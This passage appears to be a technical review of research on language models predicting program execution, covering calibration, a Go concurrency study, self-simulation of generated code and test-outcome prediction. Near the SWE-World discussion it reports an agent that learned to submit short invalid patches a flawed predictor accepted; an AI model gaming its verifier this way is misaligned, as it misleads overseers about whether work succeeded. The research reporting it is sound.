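Step 3 uses two batches to avoid overstating the model's confidence. If a model is split evenly between two outputs, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, because the tester picks whichever comes out ahead. A perfectly calibrated model would then look overconfident by 12 points. In a fresh batch, the output picked from the first batch makes up 50% of the samples on average.

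Ten samples still give only a rough estimate of the model's probability. When that probability is 0.8, all ten agree 11% of the time. Fan and colleagues show that random variation in a reported confidence raises the expected Brier score by exactly its variance, which is 0.021 for a probability of 0.7 and ten samples. Testers can subtract an estimate of this variance, or use more samples where the difference between 95% and 99% matters.

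Outputs should be grouped by type as well as value, because Python treats `1`, `1.0` and `True` as equal. Traces that run out of tokens should stay in the count as failures to answer. Dropping them would remove mostly long runs, which are likely to be among the hardest.

Measuring calibration separately for short and long runs matters because underconfidence on one group can cancel overconfidence on the other. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* gave models the same source code with a shorter and a longer input. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93% of the final outputs correctly for the shorter runs and 77% for the longer ones. If it had stated 85% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but eight points underconfident on short runs and eight points overconfident on long ones. Pooling data types could hide a similar error,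 since CWM gets string outputs wrong about three times as often as outputs of other types.

The paired inputs in that benchmark are a good template for such a test because they keep the program fixed. Across 2,397 Python pairs, switching to the longer input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. The longer inputs also change which branches run and how large the values get, so length is not the only difference. A calibration test should resample whole programs when it estimates uncertainty, as the benchmark's statistical analysis does, because several inputs or models can share one program.

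CRUXEval alone is too small to measure calibration within groups. Its 800 functions, split evenly into four groups of ten bins, leave 20 per bin. In a bin where the true rate is 80%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about seven points by chance. Several thousand programs would be better, including many that execute hundreds of lines.

The same traces could also be used to compare the sampled shares with two estimates that take less compute, the probability of the last token and the product of the token probabilities over the whole trace. If the product were as well calibrated as the sampled shares, one trace could replace twenty. If every estimate were too high, a tester could fit a correction such as Platt scaling on short runs and apply it to long ones. The correction would be of little use for the programs that take the most compute to run if it worked only on runs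 of the length used to fit it.

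## Concurrent Go programs: a test where the next step is random

In the programs discussed so far, the source and the input determine every step of a run. But many programs, such as servers and databases, do several things at once, and the order can change from one run to the next. In *When the Next Step Is Not One Step*, Hapuarachchi (2026) trained a model on traces of such programs and measured its calibration, which few studies of trace training have measured. The model did no better than a constant guess, and Hapuarachchi withdrew much of what the paper first claimed in a revised version.

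### Two workers and a scheduler

Programs in the Go language divide their work among goroutines, which Go's introductory tour defines as lightweight threads managed by the language's runtime. This program has three of them, `main` and two workers:

```go
func main() {
    done := make(chan string)
    go func() { done <- "A" }()    // worker A
    go func() { done <- "B" }()    // worker B
    fmt.Println(<-done)            // wait for one message
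}
```

The channel `done` carries messages between goroutines, and each worker tries to send its letter through it. The runtime's scheduler decides which goroutine runs when. Once `main` has created both workers, it may reach its last line and stop to wait for a message, or a worker may start on another processor core before `main` gets that far. Two runs can therefore begin with the same events and then differ:

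```text
run 1:   GoCreate A   GoCreate B   GoBlock main   ...
run 2:   GoCreate A   GoCreate B   GoStart B      ...
```

The output varies too, since the program prints whichever letter arrives first.

More thought can settle what `f(1000)` returns, but not what this program will print next time, because the code doesn't determine the output. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls uncertainty epistemic if it can be reduced and aleatoric if it can't, as with a coin toss. Logical uncertainty, such as not knowing what `f(1000)` returns, is epistemic because more thought can reduce it.

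Both kinds can occur together. The share of runs that print "A" on a given machine is fixed, but a model's estimate of it may be uncertain. Sometimes the language's rules determine a probability exactly. Go's `select` statement waits on several channels, and if more than one is ready, Go's specification requires a uniform pseudo-random choice. With two channels ready, each has a probability of 1/2 of being chosen.

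A forecast of 50% for "A" can therefore mean that the program prints "A" half the time, or that it always prints the same letter but the model can't predict which. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases by training a model to predict pairs of independent outcomes, showing it the first before it predicts the second. After seeing one run print "A", the model would still give "A" 50% for the next run if it predicts that the program picks a letter at random, but 100% if it predicts that the program always prints the same letter. The size of the change measures the model's uncertainty about the program, separately from the program's own randomness. Repeated runs of a concurrent program supply such pairs, although the Go study didn't use them this way.

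### The experiment

Hapuarachchi ran each program five times and cut every trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. The model received the source code, the trace up to the cut and the status of each goroutine (for example, running or blocked), and had to predict the type of the next event. There were six types, whose meanings come from Go's runtime source:

| Event | Meaning | Share in training | Share in test |
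|---|---|---|---|
| GoStart | a goroutine starts running | 42% | 35% |
| GoBlock | a goroutine stops to wait | 37% | 26% |
| GoUnblock | a waiting goroutine becomes ready | 17% | 6% |
| GoCreate | the program creates a goroutine | 1.5% | 21% |
| GoEnd | a goroutine finishes | 2% | 4% |
| GoSched | a goroutine gives up its turn | 0.4% | 7% |

The training data came from 63 programs, some written by hand and some generated. Each program was run five times with three cuts per run, which gave 945 examples. The test used 54 programs from GoKer, a collection of real concurrency bugs from systems such as Kubernetes and CockroachDB, each reduced to a small program. These programs gave 798 labels, about five for each cut in each program, because each run can continue differently.

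Hapuarachchi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways. One version learned from single outcomes with the usual cross-entropy loss. The other had an extra term in its loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · D(p̂ ‖ q).

Here p̂ contains the frequencies of the six events over the five runs, q contains the model's probabilities for them, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the work on inverse execution, and λ is the weight of the extra term.

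There was little reason to expect a large difference between the two, because cross-entropy on single outcomes is already lowest when q matches the observed frequencies. The extra term gives the model those frequencies directly instead of one run at a time.

### Accuracy when the next step is random

Knowing the exact frequencies wouldn't make perfect accuracy possible. If three runs continue with GoStart and two with GoBlock, the best single answer is right three times out of five. Over the whole test, choosing the most common outcome for each program and cut would get 58.9% of the labels right, the maximum for any method that gives one fixed answer per prompt.

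The limit would probably be lower on new runs, because that figure comes from choosing the most common event after seeing the labels. If two events each have a 50% chance, for example, the more common one makes up 69% of five runs on average.

These results are from the revised evaluation. The constant forecast gives each event a probability equal to its share of the training data, whatever the prompt.

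| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on single outcomes | 36.3% | 0.140 |
| Fine-tuned with the distribution term | 33.6% | 0.197 |
| Constant forecast (always GoStart) | 35.5% | 0.066 |
| Best fixed answer for each prompt | 58.9% | |

The better model beat the constant guess by six or seven labels out of 798. The standard error would be 1.7 points if the labels were independent, but they come from only 54 programs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap between the two fine-tuned versions could also be chance (p = 0.159). Simple predictors came close to the fine-tuned models by counting which event usually follows the last few, without using the source code. The models may therefore have learned little about the programs themselves from training.

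Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model has learned a distribution, because always predicting the most common event scores higher than sampling from the correct probabilities.

### Why a constant forecast looks well calibrated

The constant forecast had less than half the calibration error of either model. It gave GoStart a probability of 42% every time, and GoStart came next in 35.5% of cases. All its predictions fell into one bin, so the gap between the two accounted for nearly the whole error of 0.066. If the mix of events had been the same in training and test, the error would have been close to zero.

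Such a forecast contains no information about any particular program. It gives the same 42% whether every goroutine is waiting or ten are ready to start. Its error also depends only on the most likely event, so that error doesn't measure how badly the forecast does on the others. For example, the forecast gives GoCreate a probability of 1.5%, but it made up 21% of the test.

The fine-tuned models may have learned something about individual programs, but they were still worse calibrated than a forecast that ignores its input. A user would have had to correct their stated probabilities before relying on them.

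### Five runs give a rough target

To find out how reliable the observed frequencies were, Hapuarachchi ran programs 100 times and compared smaller samples with the result. The measure was total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(e) − q(e)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no event in common. A distance of 0.2 means that 20% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, as in this example:

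| Event | 100 runs | 5 runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoStart | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| GoBlock | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GoEnd | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. In the study, the average distance from the 100-run frequencies was 0.24 with five runs, 0.11 with 20, and 0.05 with 50.

The last figure is too favorable if the 50 runs were part of the 100, which seems likely from the numbers. Two separate halves of the 100 runs differed by 0.11, and each is exactly half that distance from the full set. By the usual square-root rule for sampling error, 50 runs would be about 0.08 from the true frequencies and 20 runs about 0.12.

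Hapuarachchi thinks noisy targets may explain why the distribution term didn't help, and recommends at least 20 runs per program. But the version trained on single outcomes learned from the same five runs per program and had the same noise. Noise in individual targets also matters less as the number of programs grows, because errors in different programs tend to cancel. For the same total number of runs, a model might learn more from 252 programs with five runs each than from 63 programs with 20.

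### Other reasons for the failure

The clearest evidence suggests that there were too few programs. The training loss of the version trained on single outcomes fell from 0.60 to 0.01 over three passes through its data. Its loss on held-out data rose from 0.468 after the first pass to 0.527 after the second and 0.566 after the third. Hapuarachchi evaluated the model from the last pass. If identical prompts had been followed by different events, the training loss could not have come so close to zero. The prefixes differed slightly between runs, so the model could memorize which event followed each one, and memorizing chance outcomes teaches a model to be overconfident.

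The mix of event types also changed between training and test. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares in the table is about 0.29, which is larger than the average error of the five-run targets. In the first evaluation, the version with the distribution term never correctly predicted GoEnd or GoSched, both rare in training. It got 44% of the GoCreate cases right despite few training examples, perhaps because `go` statements are easy to spot in the source.

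Some of the apparent randomness may come from missing information. The traces leave out local variables, the contents of channels and which goroutine holds a lock, all of which can determine whether a waiting goroutine becomes ready. Cutting two runs at the same percentage also gives only roughly the same point in the program. The 58.9% limit therefore reflects these gaps as well as the scheduler, and a model with fuller traces might exceed it. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that reducible and irreducible uncertainty can't be separated exactly.

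The frequencies also depend on how the programs ran. Hapuarachchi compiled them with Go's race detector, which looks for conflicting memory accesses. In this mode, the scheduler adds randomness to expose bugs that depend on a particular execution order. According to Go's scheduler source code, a goroutine that would normally run next has a 50% chance of going to the back of the queue instead. A model perfectly calibrated on these traces could be poorly calibrated for the same programs run without the detector.

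No experiment separates these causes. Hapuarachchi trained each version only once and names accuracy at different training-set sizes as the most important missing measurement.

### The withdrawn claims

The first version of the paper reported 36.2% accuracy for training on single outcomes and 35.8% with the distribution term, compared with 28.6% for the model before fine-tuning and 34.8% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It concluded that what the model had learned carried over to real bugs, but it didn't include the constant guess, which gets 35.5%. It also took the cluster of scores near 36% as a sign of how hard the task is, although the limit set by varying outcomes is more than 20 points higher.

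In the first version, Hapuarachchi also claimed that training on distributions reduced the calibration error from 0.205 to 0.169, but both numbers came from an experiment with prompts, not from the two fine-tuned models. In a direct comparison of those models, the one trained on distributions had the larger error. In the revised paper, Hapuarachchi calls the overall result "neutral-to-negative" and credits anonymous reviewers with substantial changes to the evaluation.

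Even in a random process, some probabilities follow from the code's logic and don't depend on the model. Suppose a goroutine waits in a `select` statement, and no other goroutine can ever send it a message or close a channel it waits on. It will never become ready, so if no other goroutine can be unblocked either, the probability of GoUnblock is exactly zero from then on. Reasoning about the code can establish this, but five runs without a GoUnblock can't, because an event with a probability of 45% would also be absent from all five about one time in twenty.

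### How far the result carries

A failure with 63 training programs doesn't show that language models can't learn distributions. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution the models hadn't trained on. Training on exact probabilities worked as well as training on sampled numbers when both used the same number of updates. This fits the Go result, where the distribution term didn't help. But the prompts in this study named the distribution, while a model of a Go program has to infer it from the code and an incomplete trace.

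The study also provides little evidence about CWM or about programs with a fixed output. It used one small model and one language, and the model predicted six event types but no variable values. Its baselines, especially the constant forecast, would still be useful in tests on ordinary programs.

A model later trained on sequences of several steps scored higher, reaching 40.1% on the same 798 labels, according to a model card (Hapuarachchi, 2026). In another model card, Hapuarachchi reports only 36.0% for a newer 8-billion-parameter model trained on single steps. The sequence-trained model also predicted an average of 10.5 steps before breaking one of the scheduler's rules, compared with about one for the earlier model. But a step can obey the rules and still be the wrong prediction, and the cards include neither error margins nor calibration results. Fine-tuning in the original study cost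 about $12, so repeating it with more programs and several training runs would not be very expensive.

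## Models that predict the behavior of code they wrote

Coding models often have to judge programs they have just written. Having written a program may affect a model's predictions about it, even though a deterministic program does the same thing whoever wrote it. The model has information about what the program should do, and it may predict that instead of what the code actually does.

### Faulty programs that look right

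Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* using what they called counterfeits, which are incorrect programs that a model generated at a moderate sampling temperature and that pass some weak check. A counterfeit for a HumanEval problem, for instance, had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests. The researchers built 12 sets of 360 to 1,190 programs from three benchmarks, with five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem.

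The first task was to classify whether each program matched its description. Random guessing would be right half the time. Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, and most of their mistakes were accepting incorrect programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not have this bias.

The models also had to predict outputs, this time without seeing the description. One counterfeit should check whether brackets are balanced, but it starts like this:

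```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
```

For the input "()", the function returns False immediately. GPT-4 identified the ")" in the string but treated the condition as not applying because the bracket comes after a "(". The code has no such exception, though one would make sense in a working bracket checker. The other models often made this kind of mistake. When a counterfeit's output differed from a correct program's, they frequently predicted the correct program's output, in some cases more often than the counterfeit's actual output.

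Finally, the models had to repair counterfeits, knowing only that the programs were wrong. Starting from scratch was usually more likely to succeed than repair. Even in the most favorable setting, repair did better on only 35 of 81 problems.

Gu and colleagues found no evidence that models had more trouble with their own counterfeits than with those of other models. Models therefore seem to be misled by code that resembles a correct solution, whichever model wrote it. The models tested on PLSemanticsBench made a similar mistake when they kept treating the plus sign as addition after the prompt had redefined it.

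### Training a model to simulate its own programs

The 2024 models had little or no training in simulating programs. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Gallil Maimon and colleagues at Meta and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem gave models such training, first by fine-tuning them on execution traces rewritten as prose. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 75.5% on CRUXEval-O when its fine-tuning data included these traces and 48.5% when it didn't.

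They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model received a contest program and an input, reasoned in prose, and stated what the program would print. The reward was +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The training set had about 143,000 combinations of program, input and output. On two test sets from a fixed collection of contest programs, this stage raised CWM's accuracy from 30% and 38% to about 89% on both.

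The group also trained a version of CWM to both write contest programs and predict outputs. The table shows how often different versions correctly predicted the output of code they had written for 282 problems from CodeContests and 287 from LiveCodeBench.

| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Meta | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Trained to solve and predict | 80.2% | 86.5% |
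| Trained only to predict | 85.0% | 88.6% |

Maimon and colleagues conclude that, contrary to the 2024 findings, models can reliably simulate their own code. The averages alone don't establish this, because they combine correct and faulty programs. In a related experiment on CodeContests, two thirds of the model's first solutions passed all the tests given with the problem. If two thirds of the outputs were as intended and the model predicted all of those correctly, an average of 80.2% would mean that it correctly predicted only 41% of the others.

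The reinforcement learning data also can't have done much to correct the habit that Gu and colleagues described, because the group kept only correct solutions for this stage. A correct program produces the intended output, so a model that predicts the intended output gets the full reward.

### Choosing among several attempts

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that used the predictions to choose between programs. Each contest problem comes with one to four public tests, which show an input and the expected output. A larger set of hidden tests decides whether a solution counts as correct. The model wrote several programs for each problem, simulated each one on the public tests, and submitted the one it predicted would pass the most.

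The method improved on a single attempt by 2 to 8 points, according to the paper's results section (the introduction gives a maximum of 5.5). The model must therefore have recognized some of its own faulty programs. If it had always predicted the intended output, nearly every program would have appeared to pass, and the choice would have been little better than random.

The group also made the same choice using real test results. The simulation gap is the performance lost when predicted results replace real ones. It was small for CWM and larger for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Qwen's gap narrowed when the predictions came from a separate copy trained only to predict. A predict-only CWM also worked well on another model's code. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the outputs of programs written by Qwen3-32B, and choosing by its predictions was nearly as good as running the tests.

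The public tests helped even though the model had already seen them when it wrote the programs, because models don't make full use of the tests they are shown. On CodeContests, a single program by Qwen3-32B passed the public tests 56.3% of the time, while at least one of ten programs passed them for 79.0% of the problems.

### Solve, simulate, fix

In the group's other method, the model improves one program step by step:

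1. It writes a solution.
2. It simulates the program on each public test and predicts the output.
3. It compares the predicted outputs with the expected ones, then either submits the program or writes a new version and returns to step 2.

One example involves typing a string `s` one character at a time. For any character, the typist may press Backspace instead, which deletes the last character typed or does nothing if there is none. The program has to decide whether the result can be a given string `t`. The model's first attempt kept a set of all strings that could be on the screen, and updated it for each character `c` like this:

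```python
for state in current_states:
    new_states.add(state + c)         # type the character
    if len(state) > 0:
        new_states.add(state[:-1])    # press Backspace
```

The mistake is the condition `len(state) > 0`, which rules out pressing Backspace on an empty screen. Suppose `s` is "ab" and `t` is "b". The typist can press Backspace in place of "a", which does nothing, and then type "b", so the answer is YES. The program never tries this, so it prints NO.

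When the model simulated the program on the public test, it predicted NO for every pair of strings, although the expected output included two YES answers. It then found and removed the faulty condition. A second simulation gave the expected output, and the model submitted the program. The model had simulated the code as written, which GPT-4 failed to do with the brackets.

The repaired program could still be too slow, because the number of possible strings can grow exponentially with the length of `s`. Predicting the output of a short test doesn't reveal this.

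### Why the simulation doesn't see the answers

Each step is a separate prompt. The prompt for step 2 contains only the program and the test's input, without the expected output or the reasoning that led to the solution. A match between predicted and expected output is evidence that the program works only if the model made its prediction independently. If the prompt contained the expected output, the model could repeat it without simulating the program. The earlier reasoning could have a similar effect because it describes what the code is meant to do.

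Even with this separation, variable names, comments and the general shape of the code still suggest its purpose. The models in the 2024 study made mistakes when they had only these clues.

During training, the group gave the model real test results in step 3, because the model's early predictions would have been so unreliable that it might have learned to ignore them. The group used the model's own predictions only when testing the finished system, which could use up to ten versions of a program and averaged 3.3.

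### How much the loop helps

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one submission each.

| Version of CWM | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Meta, no loop | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Trained only to solve, no loop | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained for the loop, predicted results | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Trained for the loop, real results | 65.3 | 63.8 |

On CodeContests, the loop scores 2.4 points higher than the solve-only version, a difference of about seven of 282 problems. The gain is modest for a much longer procedure, and some of it could be chance.

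The model's first programs were correct in 57.8% of cases, three points below the solve-only version, so learning several tasks at once may have made it a slightly weaker programmer. The loop then fixed about a quarter of the faulty programs (10.4% of all cases) and broke about one in twelve of the correct ones (5.0% of all cases), which raised accuracy to 63.2%. With real test results, the same model gained about 7.5 points instead of 5.4, so simulation provided roughly 70% of the benefit of running the tests.

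Models needed this training to benefit from the loop. When the group ran unmodified models through the same loop, the share of problems solved with one submission fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points for the released CWM, and by 10.6 and 20.1 points for Qwen3-32B. The group found that these models often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback.

Choosing among ten separate programs did better than revising one program up to nine times. Maimon and colleagues suspect that revising explores too little, because the model keeps adjusting its first idea when a different approach might work.

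### What a false pass costs

A simulated test can be wrong in two ways. In a false fail, the model predicts that a working program will fail, then rewrites it unnecessarily and may break it. In a false pass, the model predicts that a faulty program will pass and submits it.

These errors tend to have different causes. A random slip in the simulation usually produces an output that doesn't match the expected one, so the program appears to fail. A false pass requires the model to predict exactly the output that the program should have produced but didn't. With long outputs, this rarely happens by accident, but it happens when a model simulates what the code was meant to do. Yes-or-no outputs are an exception, because if a program prints NO when the right answer is YES, any wrong prediction is a false pass.

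An invented example shows how the costs add up. A company has 1,000 generated programs, of which 700 work. Its model correctly predicts a pass for 95% of the working programs and wrongly predicts one for 20% of the faulty ones:

| | Predicted pass | Predicted fail |
|---|---|---|
| 700 working programs | 665 | 35 |
| 300 faulty programs | 60 | 240 |

The predictions are right 90.5% of the time, but 60 of the 725 accepted programs (8.3%) are faulty. If each faulty program costs $50 to find and fix later, trusting the predictions costs $3,000. If real tests would catch all 60, testing the accepted programs is cheaper than trusting the predictions as long as it costs less than about $4.14 per program. Testing all 725 would cost $36 at 5 cents per program and $7,250 at $10 per program, so the company should run the tests at the first price but not the second.

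That figure depends on how many of the programs work. If only 300 of the 1,000 worked, the same model would accept 285 working programs and 140 faulty ones. A third of the accepted programs would then be faulty, and running the tests would be worthwhile if they cost up to about $16 each.

Real tests can also pass incorrect programs if they don't cover enough cases. After the loop, 82.5% of CWM's programs for CodeContests passed the public tests, but only 63.2% passed the hidden ones. At least 19% of the submissions therefore passed every public test but were still wrong. With real execution in the loop, at least 21% did. Better tests could have prevented many more errors here than better simulation.

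### Predicting tests in real projects

A bug fix in a large project may depend on code in many files, whereas a contest program fits in one. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked 12 models to predict whether real tests from SWE-bench Verified would pass. Each prompt contained the code that the test executes, so the models didn't have to search for it. The table shows four of the results.

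| Model | Failing tests it identified | Share of its "fail" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 82.1% |
| CWM | 21.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5% | 83.3% |

All of the models leaned toward predicting a pass, most of them strongly. CWM missed 79% of the failing tests. Bogomolov and Zharov think models follow what the names and comments in code suggest rather than its structure, which is close to the explanation for the counterfeits. The prompt also asked for a short explanation and estimates of memory use, running time and other details. CWM might have done better with a prompt that let it write a trace, but its skill with short functions didn't carry over to this task.

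*World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* reports much better results with CWM. Its system, WorldRepair, uses CWM to simulate patches (proposed code changes) meant to make slow programs faster. On 12,847 optimizations from 1,847 Python projects, WorldRepair ranked the right patch first 77.8% of the time and reduced the resources used to run tests by 72.1%. Simulated and real test outcomes agreed in 91.7% of cases. The false discovery rate was 4.9%, which presumably means that about one in twenty predicted passes was wrong.

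The 91.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how many patches pass. If 90% of them did, a model that always predicted a pass would agree with the tests 90% of the time. It is also surprising that CWM would be good at judging speed, because in Bogomolov and Zharov's test it predicted a running time of 0 milliseconds in 247 cases, often with the explanation that it couldn't calculate the time. Ranking two versions of the same program by speed may be easier than estimating a running time. WorldRepair concludes that simulation should complement selective testing, not replace it.

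### Comparing a patch with a known fix

Other systems judge a patch by comparing it with a fix that is known to work. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, had Claude Opus 4.5 decide whether two patches would produce the same test results. It could search the project's files but couldn't run the project. In one example from the web framework Django, both patches shorten a year to two digits:

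```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

With Python's built-in `format`, both patches would turn the year 476 into "76". But the patched file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date and fails when it gets a number. With an ordinary prompt, the model took `format` to be the built-in and called the patches equivalent. Ugare and Chandra then used a template that requires the model to state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code. With this template, the model looked up the definition and found the difference.

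On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but required 2.8 times as many steps. About half of the remaining errors were false passes, in which the model labeled two patches equivalent although only one passed the tests. On 200 comparisons between a patch and the official fix, accuracy was 93.0% with the template and 87.0% without it. The model still sometimes guessed what an outside library did from the names of its functions.

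*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for a similar task. The model writes two to four questions about a patch, searches the project for answers, and gives a probability that the patch works. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4, which judged the patches without special training. The researchers then used these probabilities as rewards to train a coding agent, which solved 62.0% of the issues, almost as many as an agent trained with real test results (62.4%). Both agents started at 60.6%, however, and such small gains leave little room for a difference between the two kinds of reward.

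These methods are useful for training, where the correct fix is available. They don't show how well a model can judge a patch for a new bug, which has no known fix to compare with. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It replaces the computer an agent works on with language models that predict what each command prints and whether the final patch passes its tests. An agent that solved 68.4% of issues with real feedback solved 60.2% with predicted feedback. Choosing the best of eight patches by predicted test results raised another agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. But the predicting models had the correct fix in their prompts, so both results are probably better than they would be on new bugs.

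Sun and colleagues also trained an agent using an unreliable version of their test predictor, which gave verdicts without reasoning first and often accepted faulty patches. After about 20 training steps, the agent began submitting short, invalid patches that the predictor marked as correct. The false-pass rate measured before training no longer indicated how often the predictor would accept the agent's faulty patches, because the agent had learned to produce the kind it wrongly accepted.

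### When to predict and when to run

When a program is quick and safe to run, running it is better than predicting its output. CWM generates 1,164 tokens of prose for a CRUXEval function, which takes about 75 trillion operations at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A computer could get the output by executing about ten lines. The contest experiments are valuable as a test of the method rather than for their predictions, since anyone can run those programs to see what they print.

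Predicting a program's results is more attractive when running it takes hours. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that train machine learning models, where one run can take up to nine hours. Given two such programs and a description of the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better one 61.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But an agent that used these predictions to discard weak candidates, and ran only the rest, reached its results six times faster than one that relied on execution alone, and its final results were 6% better.

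Such a weak predictor can help because the agent still runs the program it finally chooses. A wrong prediction may waste a run or discard a good idea, but running the chosen program will still show whether it is bad. *RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for code repair, with a predictor that ranks four proposed changes before the system runs one. The system repaired 29.2% of programs, compared with 26.3% when it used a fixed set of checks to choose, with about the same number of test runs. Updating the predictor with the results of those runs raised the figure to 31.2%.

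A prediction can also help decide which programs to test most thoroughly. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested five low-compute measures of uncertainty on three small code models. Asking the model several times whether its program was correct worked best, while the other four measures were only weakly related to correctness. They conclude that these measures can't replace running the code, but can indicate when a check that takes more compute is worthwhile. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses as a baseline the probability that the model gives to a one-word verdict on its own program, which takes even less compute.

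Sometimes the code can't be run. Zeng and colleagues point out that many private and older projects no longer have a working setup or usable tests, and that automated tools can rebuild only some of them. Even where tests exist, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that they can be brittle or fail to distinguish good patches from bad ones. When the code can't run, a prediction is better than nothing, but nobody can check it on that project, so the best available estimate of its reliability comes from similar projects that do run.

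If a program might delete files or send out private data, a prediction that it is harmless is a poor reason to run it on a real machine, because one wrong prediction could do serious damage. Running it in an isolated copy of the system shows what it actually does, at little risk. Prediction is more useful when no such copy exists, for example when a command would change a live database, and then mainly as a reason to stop. Taking a predicted failure seriously does little harm, but the command still needs a backup and someone's approval even if the model predicts it will succeed.

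A system that runs only the programs its predictor favors will find the predictor's false passes but not its false fails, since it never runs the rejected programs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their reliability checks apply only to the kinds of candidates the system has actually run. Running a small random sample of the rejected programs would reveal false fails too. The system has to repeat this sampling whenever the coding model changes, because a new version may make mistakes the predictor has never seen.

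## When the program being predicted includes the predictor

A model can predict a program it wrote the same way it predicts any other program. Prediction becomes harder when running the program also runs the model, as when a coding agent examines or changes its own software.

### Three meanings of "own code"

An agent's "own code" can mean the programs it has written, its scaffold, or the language model. The scaffold is the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, calls the model and carries out its commands. The model consists of its weights (billions of learned numbers) and the inference code that uses them to compute each token.

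Training on traces covers the programs a model writes, since these are ordinary code. It covers a scaffold only in part, as this small one shows:

```python
def agent(task):
    reply = model(task)
    if "DONE" in reply:
        return "finished"
    return run(reply)
```

A line-level trace shows what `reply` contains after the second line has run, but not how the reply was computed, because the computation happens on another machine or in compiled code, where Python's tracer can't follow it. From such traces, a model can learn that a reply containing "DONE" makes the function return "finished". To predict the reply itself, the model has to predict its own output. If the scaffold samples replies at a temperature above zero, the reply also varies between runs, so even perfect knowledge of the code wouldn't be enough to predict it exactly.

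Tracing the model's arithmetic would be impractical. CWM performs about 64 billion operations to produce one token, and tracing them with one row per operation would take about 1.5 trillion tokens at the average length of its trace rows.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, contrast language models with the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can simulate any Turing machine, including itself. A language model cannot internally run itself on another prompt and observe the result. An agent can make an extra call to the same model, but then it is running the model instead of predicting its output.

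### A program that does the opposite

For some programs, more computing power doesn't help. Suppose a predictor M takes a program's source code and returns the probability that the program will output 1. M is deterministic and always gives an answer. The program D calls M on D's own source, which a program can obtain by reading its own file:

```python
def D():
    p = M(source_of_D)
    return 1 if p < 0.5 else 0
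```

If M returns 0.3, D outputs 1, which M had given a probability of only 30%. If M returns 0.8, D outputs 0, which M had given only 20%. If M returns exactly 0.5, D outputs 0. M's squared error is therefore at least 0.25, the same as that of a forecaster that always answers 50%. Improving M doesn't help, because D calls the improved version too.

The size of the error depends on the threshold. If D compared `p` with 0.9 instead, M could return 0.89. D would then output 1, and the squared error would be only about 0.01.

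M can't predict D by simulating it, either. D calls M, so M would have to simulate itself simulating D, and so on without end. A predictor whose answer D doesn't use can easily find D's output by running D. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) objects that arguments from self-reference don't rule out one agent predicting a different agent, which takes only slightly more computing power than the other agent has.

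The halting theorem has a similar proof. Suppose a program H could decide whether any given program eventually stops. Then a program E could call H on E's own source, run forever if H answers "stops", and stop if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong about E in both cases, so no such H can exist. The high scores on HaltEval-prelim are consistent with the theorem, which only rules out being right about every program, and nobody built that benchmark's programs to defeat the models.

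Something like D can also arise by accident. Suppose a scaffold has the model estimate the probability that its final patch will pass the tests, and repairs the patch whenever the estimate is below 50%. If the repairs usually work, most forecasts of failure will be wrong, because each one triggers a repair. The scaffold can avoid this by asking for the probability that the unrepaired patch would pass, since the forecast doesn't affect that result.

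### When prediction takes longer than running

A variant of D shows that prediction can't always be faster than running the code. Here M has to return the output itself, 0 or 1, and the program waits at most 60 seconds for it:

```python
def late():
    answer = ask(M, source_of_late, seconds=60)
    if answer is None:      # M took too long
        return 0
    return 1 - answer
```

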